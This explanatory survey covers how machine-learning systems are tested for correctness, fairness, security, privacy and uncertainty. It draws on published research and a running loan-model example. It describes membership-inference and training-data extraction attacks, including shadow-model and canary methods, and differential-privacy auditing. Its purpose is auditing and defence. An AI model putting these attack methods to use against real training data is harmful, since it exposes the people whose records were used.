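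A system can pass one kind of test and fail the other. The broker is an authorised user, so access controls won't stop the false applications. Encrypting the loan records during training doesn't guarantee privacy, because the finished model's answers may still reveal information about them. Conversely, even if the model withstands every altered application, a thief may still be able to download the file of old loans.

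Ordinary security measures can still make attacks on the model harder. If each application independently has a 1% chance of success, and the bank allows the broker five applications instead of 500, the chance of at least one success falls from over 99% to about 5%.

### Was this record in the training data?

The standard privacy test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. The tester trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data (a member) or a new one from the same population (a non-member). The attacker can query the model and must guess whether the record is a member.

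Models tend to make smaller errors on their training data, so in a simple attack, the attacker guesses that a record was used in training whenever the model's error on it is below a threshold.

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Suppose an attack catches 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success on members and on non-members, is:

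(2% + 99.9%)/2 ≈ 51%

A membership inference attack, which guesses whether a person's data was used to train a model, can seriously violate some people's privacy even when its overall accuracy is barely better than a coin flip. Suppose an attack is tested on 10,000 members of the training data and 10,000 non-members, and it flags 200 members and only 10 non-members. Its accuracy is about 51%, but anyone it flags was in the training data with 95% probability, which is a serious privacy failure for those 200 members.

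The attacker can be less confident in each flag when non-members make up more of the population. With a million non-members instead of 10,000, the attack would flag 1,000 of them, or five for every member it flags. The true-positive and false-positive rates don't depend on the ratio of members to non-members, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting them.

Two ways of scoring membership inference attacks gave very different results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. One earlier attack identified 2.2% of members (examples used in training) at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a balanced accuracy of 53.5%. The simple threshold attack had a higher balanced accuracy, 59.4%, but identified practically no members at that false-positive rate. It was mostly good at recognising non-members, which reveals much less than recognising members.

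Carlini and colleagues' own attack accounts for some records being harder than others. They trained 256 "shadow models" on random halves of the data, so each image was in the training data of half the models. They then checked whether the target model's confidence on an image was more like that of the shadow models trained with the image or those trained without it. This attack identified 8.4% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A tester who used only the simple threshold attack would have concluded that the same model leaked almost nothing.

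### Memorised text and planted records

An extraction test checks whether an attacker can recover the training data. For a language model, the tester enters the beginning of a training document and checks whether the model continues with the original wording. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the two tests assume the attacker has different knowledge: a candidate record for membership inference, and a long enough piece of its beginning for extraction.

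A correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation, because a model can guess a common phrase. Testers can deal with this by planting artificial records, known as canaries, and keeping similar ones out of the training data for comparison. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, did this while fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron. Their method had these steps:

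1. Generate two sets of 3,000 canaries in the same way.
2. Put one set into the training data, possibly several times, and hold the other back.
3. For extraction, give the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each canary and compare its next 10 with the original. Count the near matches among planted canaries and subtract those among held-back ones.
4. For membership inference, measure how much more probable each canary's text became after fine-tuning, and check how well this separates the two sets.

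The choice of canary affects the result. Random strings of tokens stand out, but light fine-tuning may not be enough for a model to learn them. Ordinary emails are realistic but harder to detect. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write emails at a high randomness setting, which produced text that was odd but usually readable. Tests with these canaries probably overestimate the risk for a typical email, which is reasonable when the goal is to protect the most exposed people. The canaries also contain no personal data, so engineers can freely read and repeat them.

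Some companies release artificial data generated by a private model instead of the model itself. To test such data for leaks, Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on it and looked for traces of the original canaries in that model. This test can detect small shifts in wording across the whole dataset, even if no canary appears in it.

### From an attack to a value of epsilon

All these tests depend on how good the attack is. Differential privacy instead sets a limit that applies to every attack. If two datasets differ by one record, then for any set of possible results, the probability that training on one dataset gives a result in that set is at most e^ε times the probability with the other, plus δ. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection, and delta (δ) is a very small allowance for failure.

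Now choose the set of results that would lead an attacker to say "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of this set is the attack's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. As Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, this gives:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, a membership inference attack with a 0.1% false positive rate can correctly identify at most 0.27% of the training set's members. If an attack identifies 2% at the same false positive rate, e^ε must be at least 20, so ε must be at least about 3. A developer who claimed an epsilon of 1 would be wrong, unless the attack's result was due to chance.

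To rule out luck, an auditor can train many models with and without one chosen record. Suppose there are 1,000 of each, and the attack flags 20 of the models trained with the record and one of those trained without it. At 95% confidence, the true-positive rate could be as low as 1.2% and the false-positive rate as high as 0.56%, so epsilon is at least 0.8, which is consistent with the claim. If the attack flags the same percentages with 10,000 models of each kind, the limits are 1.7% and 0.18%, so epsilon must be at least 2.2 and the claim is false.

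Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, ran a larger audit of this kind on a published training method that claimed an epsilon of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. Their attack had a true-positive rate of 4.922% and a false-positive rate of 0.174%. Even with very wide confidence intervals, epsilon had to be above 2.79, over ten times the claimed value, because a bug made the added noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). They estimated that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

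Repeated training takes little compute for a digit classifier but is impractical for a large language model. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a method that needs only one training run. The auditor includes each canary with probability one half, trains the model, and guesses which canaries were included. The resulting limit on epsilon may be looser, and the simple intervals above don't apply because all the guesses concern the same model.

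A failed audit is much more informative than a passed one. *DP-Auditorium* (2023) explains that a private method can fail only through sampling error, which the auditor can make as unlikely as desired. A pass may only mean that the attack or the statistics were weak. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), the best analysis detected a violation when the claimed epsilon was 1.27 and the true epsilon was 1.57. A more direct analysis missed the violation even when the true epsilon was 2.17.

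Cebere and colleagues developed a check that needs less computation and works much like a unit test. It runs the code on two datasets that differ by one record, keeps the random noise identical, and compares the values inside the program. Suppose a function counts customers, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of one. Adding a customer changes the doubled count by two, so the check fails and identifies the faulty line. They audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. In one, the code removed extreme values from the data but then mistakenly used the original data in the calculation. The researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

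### Membership tests that measured something else

Testing membership inference requires members and non-members from the same population. Researchers often can't arrange this for language models, because developers have already trained them on huge, sometimes secret, collections of text. Many researchers therefore assemble the two groups after training. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. An attack can do well on this test by recognising how old a page is.

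Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers that looked only at the text and never queried a model. These beat the published attacks on all eight datasets they examined. On WikiMIA, a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Checking the dates mentioned in a page caught 52.3%. Even a one-month gap between members and non-members can matter, because terms such as "GPT-4" were about 25 times as common in research papers from March 2023 as in those from February. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership tests on language models, found strong differences between members and non-members in six datasets.

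Duan and colleagues instead used the official training and test portions of the Pile, a public text collection. They measured attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing would score 0.5. Outside computer code, every attack scored below 0.6 on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Two likely reasons are that developers typically train on each text only about once and that members and non-members share many phrases. On average, 32.5% of seven-word sequences in the "non-member" Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

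Newer benchmarks try to make the two groups comparable. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models that developers saved partway through training. Text used before that point counts as members, and text scheduled for later counts as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the text beforehand, both groups come from the same population. Blind classifiers scored about 0.5, as expected when the groups are comparable. But none of the six published attacks did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

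*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. Blind classifiers again scored 0.5, but the best attacks averaged 0.68. The higher score came largely from curated maths problems. On the general text used early in training, the best simple attack reached only 0.59. Deliberately mismatching the groups shifted scores by up to 0.42, which is enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

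These results are good evidence that the early successes were mostly artefacts, but they don't show that language models are private. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models for a version of Carlini and colleagues' attack. The attack succeeded on models of up to a billion parameters, though AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Because AUC is an average, it can be low even when an attacker identifies a few people with near certainty. Duan and colleagues also found that attacks often classify a training text as a non-member after someone changes a few words, even though a near-copy can reveal the same personal information.

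Another response was to test whole datasets. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work that combines weak signals from many texts, which is much easier than identifying a single text. This could help a publisher find out whether a developer used its archive, but not a patient who wants to know whether one medical record was used.

### What private training costs small groups

DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy, limits each example's influence and adds random noise at every training step. Both can reduce accuracy more for small groups, which have fewer examples to outweigh the noise and may need larger adjustments than the limit allows.

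Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that a model trained with differential privacy to classify people's gender from photos was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and that the gap was larger than without private training. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) gives an extreme example using handwritten digits, with few 8s in the training data. Private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for the well-represented digits and by 68 points for 8s. Overall accuracy would barely show the larger drop for 8s if they were just as rare in the test data.

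The 2022 paper *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* defines a suitable measure, the privacy cost gap, which is how much more accuracy one group loses than another when a model is trained with differential privacy. Here the gap is 61 points.

The 2020 paper found that private training didn't always reduce accuracy more for the minority group on two census datasets. It concluded that the result also depends on the model, the privacy method and how complex each group's data are. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that small groups lost more accuracy in X-ray classification and in predicting patient deaths. It also reports a smaller gap at similar levels of privacy with PATE, an alternative that combines the noisy votes of several models trained on separate parts of the data.

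Poor tuning may explain some of the gap. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) discusses earlier researchers' inference that the problem arises mainly when engineers reuse settings chosen for a non-private model. If so, a fair comparison would require tuning each model separately.

Small groups may get less privacy as well as less accuracy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated epsilon for individual records and found that groups with lower accuracy generally had weaker privacy guarantees. On a set of face photos, the average epsilon was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Making a model fairer could also change these risks, but *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) identifies the effect of common fairness methods on privacy leaks in subgroups as a research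 gap.

A tester should therefore measure both accuracy and leakage for each group, but the leakage test needs a lot of data. With only 100 non-members from a group, one false alarm is a false-positive rate of 1%, so the tester can't measure how many members an attack would identify at a rate of 0.1%.

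## How are test suites put together, and what runs after release?

To add a fairness metric or a privacy attack to a test suite, a team has to decide what data to run it on, when to run it and what result counts as a failure. Most suites also contain many smaller checks, including tests of single functions.

### From one function to the whole system

A unit test checks one small piece of code. For the loan model, a test might give the function that calculates debt ratios a monthly income of $4,000 and debt payments of $1,200, and fail unless the function returns 30%. Training code is harder to check this way because training is slow. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist from Google, recommends running a single training step on random data, which catches many mistakes in how the code uses its libraries.

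Data tests can check that every income in the records is positive and reject a model that uses a forbidden column such as age. A useful privacy test deletes a customer's record from the main database and checks that it also disappears from the training files.

Model tests run the trained model on data kept out of training. Breck and colleagues suggest setting limits for each important slice of the data, such as each country, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy in one country falls by 50%.

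System tests, which engineers often call integration tests, send data through the whole pipeline. They can catch a mismatch between parts that work separately, such as when the training code uses annual income but the application form collects monthly income.

Regression tests repeat these checks after a change, and an automated gate can block any model that fails. The gate needs fixed limits as well as comparisons with the previous version, because if it allows each release to be one point less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall ten points over ten releases.

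The ML Test Score contains 28 checks, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. When Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams, they found that none of the checks was in place at more than 80% of them. One check covers fairness, so at least a fifth of the teams didn't have it. The exact number is unclear because the paper plots average scores, in which a manual test counts for half a point and an automated test for a full point. A speech team said its system couldn't be biased because it only received "vectors of numbers". When asked whether the system worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had missed something.

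The scoring also makes fairness and privacy easy to skip. A team's score is the lowest of its four group totals, and a score above 5 counts as "exceptional". The fairness check and the main privacy check are in different groups, so a team could omit both and still score 6. None of the 28 checks covers deliberate attacks on a model.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Many of these tests need a test oracle, which learned models often lack. Engineers have several workarounds, all with weaknesses.

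The simplest approximate check is a numerical tolerance, used when the tester has a reference value but expects small rounding differences. For example, an "almost equal" assertion in Python can require a default probability to match 0.154 to three decimal places, which allows a difference of just under 0.0005. Openja and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 25% of the assertions in deep learning libraries accepted approximate results. However, the reference value often comes from an older version of the same program. If that version was wrong, the test will pass when the program repeats the error and may fail when someone fixes it.

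Metamorphic tests check whether a model's outputs for two related inputs compare as expected. The flip test for fairness is one example. Another adds $10,000 to an applicant's existing debt and checks that the predicted chance of default doesn't fall. Neither requires knowing the correct prediction, but a useless model that gives everyone a 10% chance of default passes both. The expected relation can also be wrong, since someone who reliably repays a small debt may be a better risk than someone with no credit history.

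Templates let a tester write an expected answer once and apply it to many inputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software this way. To test whether a model recognises negative opinions, the tester writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Three negations, four verbs and five things produce 60 sentences, including "I didn't love the food", and the model should label all of them negative. CheckList also includes two kinds of metamorphic test:

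- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make the message look more positive.

CheckList revealed large differences between models with similar accuracy. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard sentiment dataset. But on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Both models are now very old, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the same kinds of input change to large language models.

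In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. But the failure rate on template sentences is a poor guide to how often real customers will see a failure, and 60 variations on one sentence are much weaker evidence than 60 unrelated sentences. Testers can also write templates only for problems they think of. CheckList's suggested list of abilities includes fairness and robustness but not privacy or calibration.

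A statistical threshold applies to many cases together. For example, a test might require a model to correctly predict the outcomes of at least 88% of past loans. The model can get individual cases wrong and still pass, but the test requires past cases with known outcomes.

A team can use a language model to grade open-ended answers. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products with language models. Three used such graders, for instance to check whether a chatbot's answers matched the documents it had retrieved. Another participant rejected the idea because the grader was a "black box".

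A grader can be wrong often enough to make its results misleading. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. A grader that catches 40 of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of the good ones will flag 135. The chatbot's error rate then appears to be 13.5% instead of 5%, and about 70% of the flags are false alarms. The team can estimate the grader's error rates by having experts check a sample, but it then needs a human oracle again for that sample.

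### Random variation and flaky tests

Training usually involves random numbers, so the same code can produce a slightly different model each time. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) examined 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests. Randomness in the algorithms caused 45 of them, and the most common fix was to adjust the test's threshold. The main cause can differ in other numerical software. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) attributed 30 of 62 flaky tests in a quantum computing library to floating-point arithmetic, typically with very strict tolerances, and 4 to randomness.

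A looser threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Suppose a test fails when the loan model's accuracy is below the threshold. Accuracy varies between training runs, following a bell curve with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A bug lowers the mean to 89%.

| Test | False alarms when the code is correct | Chance of missing the bug |
|---|---|---|
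| One run, limit 89.5% | 16% | 16% |
| One run, limit 89% | 2% | 50% |
| One run, limit 88.5% | 0.1% | 84% |
| Average of four runs, limit 89.5% | 2% | 2% |

Averaging four runs reduces both kinds of error, but it takes four times as much computation. Rerunning a failed test and accepting the first pass makes faulty code much more likely to pass. With a limit of 89.5%, the faulty code has a 16% chance of passing a single run and a 40% chance of passing at least one of three.

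False alarms also add up across a suite. If 20 independent tests each have a 2% false-alarm rate, correct code will fail at least one of them about a third of the time. Developers therefore have a strong reason to choose loose limits. Xia, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *FASER*, studied 87 tests with random results and found that 23 had limits they could tighten while still letting correct code pass over 99% of the time. (An earlier tool, FLEX, presented at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021), adjusted limits to fix flaky tests and proposed changes to 28 of 35.)

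One of the loose tests was for an attack in CleverHans, a library that people use to test the security of models. The test passed if the attacked model kept its original answer on fewer than 50% of inputs. Xia and colleagues weakened the attack by changing a minus sign to a plus sign in the code, and the test still passed. They recommended lowering the limit to 29%. A weakened attack makes every model tested with it look more secure.

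Developers can also fix the seed, the starting value for the random numbers, so that every run gives the same result. This stops most of the flakiness, but it can hide a fault that appears only with other seeds.

### A release suite for the loan model

Here is a small suite with one test per property. The limits are illustrative, and a real bank would have to justify its own.

| Property | Data and test | Passes if | Runs after | Who acts on a failure |
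|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 10,000 recent loans with known outcomes | It approves at least 88% of those who repaid and refuses at least 60% of those who defaulted | Retraining or a new cutoff | Credit risk team |
| Fairness | 8,600 borrowers from each group who repaid | The 95% interval for the gap in approval rates lies within 5 points either way | Retraining or a new cutoff | Fair lending officer |
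| Security | 300 applications that deserve refusal, with false statements added by a tester who knows the defences | The system approves none | Retraining, a new cutoff or new income checks | Security team |
| Privacy | 10,000 training records and 10,000 comparable records kept out of training | An attack that wrongly flags 10 outside records identifies at most 30 training records | Retraining | Privacy officer |
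| Uncertainty | 2,000 borrowers with a predicted default rate of 3% | Between 2% and 4% defaulted | Retraining | Loan pricing team |

The fairness test also runs when only the cutoff changes, because a new cutoff can change approval rates more for one group than another. With a margin of about one point, the measured gap has to be below about four points to pass. A perfectly calibrated model would pass the uncertainty test about 99% of the time, but the model from the first section, with 9% defaults, would clearly fail.

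The security test has to cover the whole application system, because the loan model can't tell whether someone has lied about their income. The bank needs to know whether its income checks catch the lie. As before, if all 300 test attempts are refused, the bank can rule out only success rates above about 1%.

If a new model fails the suite, the bank keeps using the old one. But the old model may have the same problem, so the bank should run the suite on both. It also needs to replace the test loans from time to time. If engineers try 20 versions on the same loans and release the first that passes, that version may have passed by chance without being fair.

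### Suites for chatbots and agents

Teams that build products on language models often rely on much less formal tests. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025, 12 said they started with "vibe checks", in which they try some prompts and judge the answers by feel. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 consulted experts and 13 used some automated tests. One participant described standard benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product. The sample is too small to estimate how common each practice is, but van der Maden and colleagues also cite a Microsoft survey in which only 36.3% of respondents reported having proper evaluation mechanisms.

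Informal checks of a model's output, or "vibe checks", can grow into a test suite. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters and scored each result out of ten in a spreadsheet. In interviews for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), practitioners described finding new cases when colleagues or early users encountered failures. A team can save each failure as a test case and rerun it whenever someone edits the prompt. But a suite that grows only from complaints will probably contain few tests for privacy leaks or unfair decisions, because the people affected often can't see them.

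A team may also be unable to tell from a failed test what to fix. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a loan, the fault could be in the prompt, the document search or the model. Van der Maden and colleagues call this difficulty the "results-actionability gap". Testing the document search separately would narrow down the cause.

Agents are language models that can take actions such as running commands or browsing websites, so they need tests of what they do as well as what they write. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They found conventional software tests in 87.3% and tests related to security or safety in 60.5%. One browser agent's tests, for example, check that it can't open prohibited websites and that it removes password fields from its record of a page. Only eight projects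 (5.1%) had tests for adversarial attacks such as prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file tricks the agent into following an attacker's instructions. These figures count tests in the code, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that the tests are effective.

### Monitoring after release

Breck and colleagues recommend releasing a new model to a small share of users first, a practice known as canarying, and keeping the old version ready in case of problems. For the loan model, this could quickly reveal crashes or a sudden drop in approvals, but not whether the new borrowers will repay.

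Monitoring tools often look for drift, a change in the data or in how the data relate to outcomes. One common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a bank checking applicants' incomes, the test compares the share of applicants below each income level in two periods and takes the largest difference. With 1,000 applications in each period, a difference of about 6 percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000, about 0.6 points is enough, so a large bank may get alerts about changes too small to matter. A bank that tests 40 columns every month should expect about two false alarms a month when nothing has changed.

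Drift in the inputs doesn't prove that the predictions have become worse. A test of the inputs can also miss a real change, such as when a recession makes loan applicants default more often than similar applicants did before.

To detect that, the bank needs to know whether borrowers repaid. An advertising system gets its outcome, a click or no click, within seconds, but the bank may replace its loan model several times before it has all the repayment results. Breck and colleagues suggest paying people to label recent cases when outcomes are slow to arrive. This works for photos, but nobody can tell from an application whether the person will repay, so early missed payments are probably the best available warning.

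Missing group labels also make fairness harder to monitor. Suppose the bank gets 5,000 applications a month, 10% of applicants volunteer their race, and 10% of those belong to group B. The bank then gets 50 labelled applications from group B a month and needs 20 months to collect 1,000. It could find a very large gap in approval rates sooner, but a gap of a few percentage points could go unnoticed for over a year.

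### A survey of 91 practitioners

For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning. They recruited 63 through social media and direct messages, and 28 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Most respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer.

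Most respondents (77%) said they monitor systems in use. Automated monitoring was the most common approach (47% of all respondents), followed by manual checks (19%) and user feedback (9%). Respondents mainly tracked model performance, response time, computing resources and drift, and tracked fairness and privacy far less often. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in use aren't monitored at all. Both results can be true, because someone who monitors one of five models would count towards the 77%.

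Seventy percent had encountered problems in systems that were already in use. Naveed and colleagues grouped the problems as follows:

| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Model performance | 38% |
| Response time | 25% |
| Infrastructure | 14% |
| Security and privacy | 11% |
| Fairness | 8% |
| Inconsistent or unreliable output | 3% |
| Accessibility | 1% |

These percentages add up to 100, so they are probably shares of the problems people mentioned, not shares of people. They are also weak evidence about how often fairness problems occur, because everyone who uses a slow system notices it, while a team that doesn't compare groups may never notice unequal treatment. In the same survey, about 75% of the people who monitor their systems had encountered problems, compared with roughly half of those who don't, which fits this explanation. The gap is probably there because monitoring reveals problems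 or because teams start monitoring after something goes wrong.

When asked what they prioritise, respondents gave fairness, privacy and security 8% of their choices each, not far behind model performance at 12%. Choosing an item on a list takes much less effort than building a monitor, so the low rate of fairness monitoring is better evidence of what teams do. Only 34% answered the question about what makes monitoring difficult. They mostly described extra work, false alarms and complicated setup, but one person said a lack of balanced data made it hard to ensure fairness across subgroups.

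Finding and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of respondents and at least three days for about 40%. For the loan model, that time would follow the wait for the first sign of a problem.

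## Which properties does research study, and which do project test files check?

In the survey of 91 practitioners, respondents described their own habits. Research papers and public test files are more direct records because anyone can count them. In both, correctness gets far more attention than fairness, security, privacy or uncertainty. But the most detailed count of test files is imprecise, because many of the tests it labelled "fairness" or "security" checked other things.

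### What researchers study

Zhang and colleagues' survey covers research from 2007 to June 2019, and 85% of the papers date from 2016 or later. Of its 144 papers, 93 were mainly about correctness or robustness. Correctness accounted for 38.7% of the papers, robustness and security for 26.8%, and fairness for 12.0%. Fewer than six papers tested privacy.

The surveyed papers also focused mostly on one kind of learning. About 120 tested supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers, as the bank's old loans do. Three tested unsupervised learning, in which the examples come without answers, and only one tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

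These figures are out of date, and they probably understated privacy research even in 2019. Membership inference researchers usually call their work attacks or audits, so a survey of "testing" papers can easily miss it.

Research on fairness has grown a lot since the 2019 survey, which included about 17 fairness papers. *Contexts Matter* (2024) includes a review of five years of papers on testing deep learning systems (large neural networks) for fairness. The search found 485 papers, of which 53 met the criteria. That is about three times as many as in the 2019 survey, even though the review left out case studies and other purely empirical work. The two searches used different rules, so the ratio is only a rough comparison.

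*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviews 95 studies, selected from 1,722 records in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The studies include methods for making software fairer as well as for testing its fairness. Most of the research concerns group fairness and post-processing, which adjusts the outputs of a finished model, for example by giving each group its own cutoff. Researchers have paid less attention to individual fairness, which flip tests measure, and to the causes of bias. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found little collaboration with industry and rated the methods low to medium for technology readiness, or how close they are to routine use.

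They searched for papers with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords. That search would miss a study of unequal error rates in face recognition if the word "software" didn't appear in those fields, so the count of 95 is probably much too low.

Neither review counts papers on the other properties. Fairness research could have tripled while its share of all testing research fell, if work on chatbot accuracy grew even faster. So there is good evidence that researchers publish more on fairness than in 2019, but not that the balance between properties has changed.

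### Eleven projects and 1,588 test cases

The most detailed evidence on practice comes from Openja and colleagues, who read test files by hand. Of the 500 most-starred projects they considered, 138 passed every filter except the one for programming language. Only 11 of these had tests in Python or C/C++, which is surprising because they call these the main languages for machine learning. These 11 projects may therefore be unusual in ways that nobody has checked.

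The researchers randomly sampled test cases from the latest stable release of each project, 1,588 in total. They use "test case" for what is usually a group of small checks on one piece of code. The first author labelled 800 test cases and five other people shared the rest. The labels recorded which property each test checked and how, and the group settled disagreements by discussion.

The table shows the percentage of each project's tests that received the two labels most relevant here. A dash means the researchers reported none.

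| Project | Purpose | Domain in the study | Test cases sampled | "Bias and fairness" | "Security and privacy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Self-driving vehicles | Vision | 207 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| NanoDet | Detecting objects on mobile devices | Vision | 40 | 5.9% | – |
| Paperless-ng | Archiving scanned documents | Vision and language | 196 | – | 6.5% |
| DeepSpeech | Speech recognition | Language | about 120 | 1.2% | – |
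| Mycroft | Voice assistant | Language | 202 | – | 0.4% |
| MMF | Research on vision and language models | Language | 23 | – | – |
| LightFM | Recommendations | Recommendation | 55 | 3.8% | – |
| Qlib | Investment | Recommendation | 46 | – | – |
| DeepChem | Drug discovery and chemistry | Application platform | 263 | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Magenta | Generating music and art | Application platform | 164 | 0.3% | – |
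| NuPIC | Brain-inspired learning | Application platform | 270 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Applied to the samples, these percentages come to only about 27 test cases labeled fairness (1.7% of 1,588) and 21 labeled security and privacy (1.3%). DeepChem alone accounts for about 17 of the 27, and Paperless-ng for about 13 of the 21. These counts are rough estimates. Magenta's 0.3% would be half a test case, so the researchers probably calculated the percentages from the smaller checks inside each test case.

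A dash doesn't prove that a project has no such test, because the sample may have missed it. DeepChem has 828 test cases, and the researchers sampled 263. If only two of the 828 tested a given property, the sample had a 47% chance of missing both.

### What the tests mostly check

Correctness and consistency were the most common properties in every domain. One consistency test runs the same prediction twice and fails if the scores differ, so a loan model that refuses the same qualified applicants every time would pass.

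About a quarter of the tests were negative tests, which give the software bad input, such as text for a function that expects an image, and check that it reports an error. Another quarter made direct assertions about a result, such as that it had a certain type or was within a tolerance of an expected value. About 10% used statistics such as means or correlations, and 9% checked that a value was within an expected range.

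Another 9% used what Openja and colleagues call "membership testing", which means checking whether a list or other collection contains a certain item, such as whether a dataset has a column called "income". It is unrelated to membership inference.

Backtesting, which tries out a strategy on historical data, was the rarest method, at 0.24%. Only Qlib used it, to see how trading rules would have performed in past markets. Evaluating the loan model on past loans is similar.

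Openja and colleagues also sorted the tests into 13 types. Unit tests made up 29%, tests of a model on its own 27%, and tests of input data 18%. Tests of whole systems made up 8%, and integration tests, which check that parts work together, made up 6%. Only about 2% were specifically regression tests, and these came from three projects. DeepSpeech, for instance, reruns one set of algorithm tests 25 times after every update. Teams may also rerun their other tests after a change.

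Openja and colleagues' figures for stages of work need more careful reading because they are averages over 15 testing methods, with each method counted equally, however rare it is. On average, 20% of a method's testing happens in model training, 16% in feature engineering, 11% in evaluation, 6% in monitoring and 4% in deployment. Backtesting has the same weight as approximate comparison, which is about 70 times as common. Half of backtesting happens in data collection, and this alone raises that stage's figure from about 8.5% to 11.3%.

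Training probably ranks first among the stages, since it also ranks first for several of the most common methods. But the 20% figure can't be taken as the share of tests that engineers wrote for training code.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Openja and colleagues put three meanings of "bias" in machine learning under "bias and fairness". The first is unfair treatment of a group. The second is a constant inside a neural network. If a unit multiplies its input by 2 and adds 3, the 3 is its bias. The third is "inductive bias", the assumptions that a learning algorithm uses to generalise from examples, such as a preference for simple patterns.

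The researchers counted checks for overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training data closely but does badly on new data. These checks were most common in DeepChem, the project with the highest fairness percentage. DeepChem predicts things like how well a molecule dissolves, so it's hard to see which groups of people most of its tests could compare.

Other tests with this label switched a layer's bias constant on and off. The label covered a method for matching predictions to objects during training in NanoDet, and an inductive bias of networks that process graphs in DeepSpeech. The researchers also mention tests of pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing parts of it.

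None of the fairness tests that Openja and colleagues describe in detail compares groups of people. A few others may, because they list "classification fairness" as an example, but they don't say how many tests compared results by sex, age or race. The estimate of 27 fairness tests is therefore probably much too high for fairness in the ordinary sense. Excluding DeepChem lowers the estimate to about 10.

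The stages at which these tests run support this reading. Openja and colleagues place 57% of the fairness tests in training, 21% in evaluation and none in monitoring. The bank needs a trained model to compare approval rates between groups, so most tests of that kind should appear under evaluation, whereas checks on a layer's constants belong in training code.

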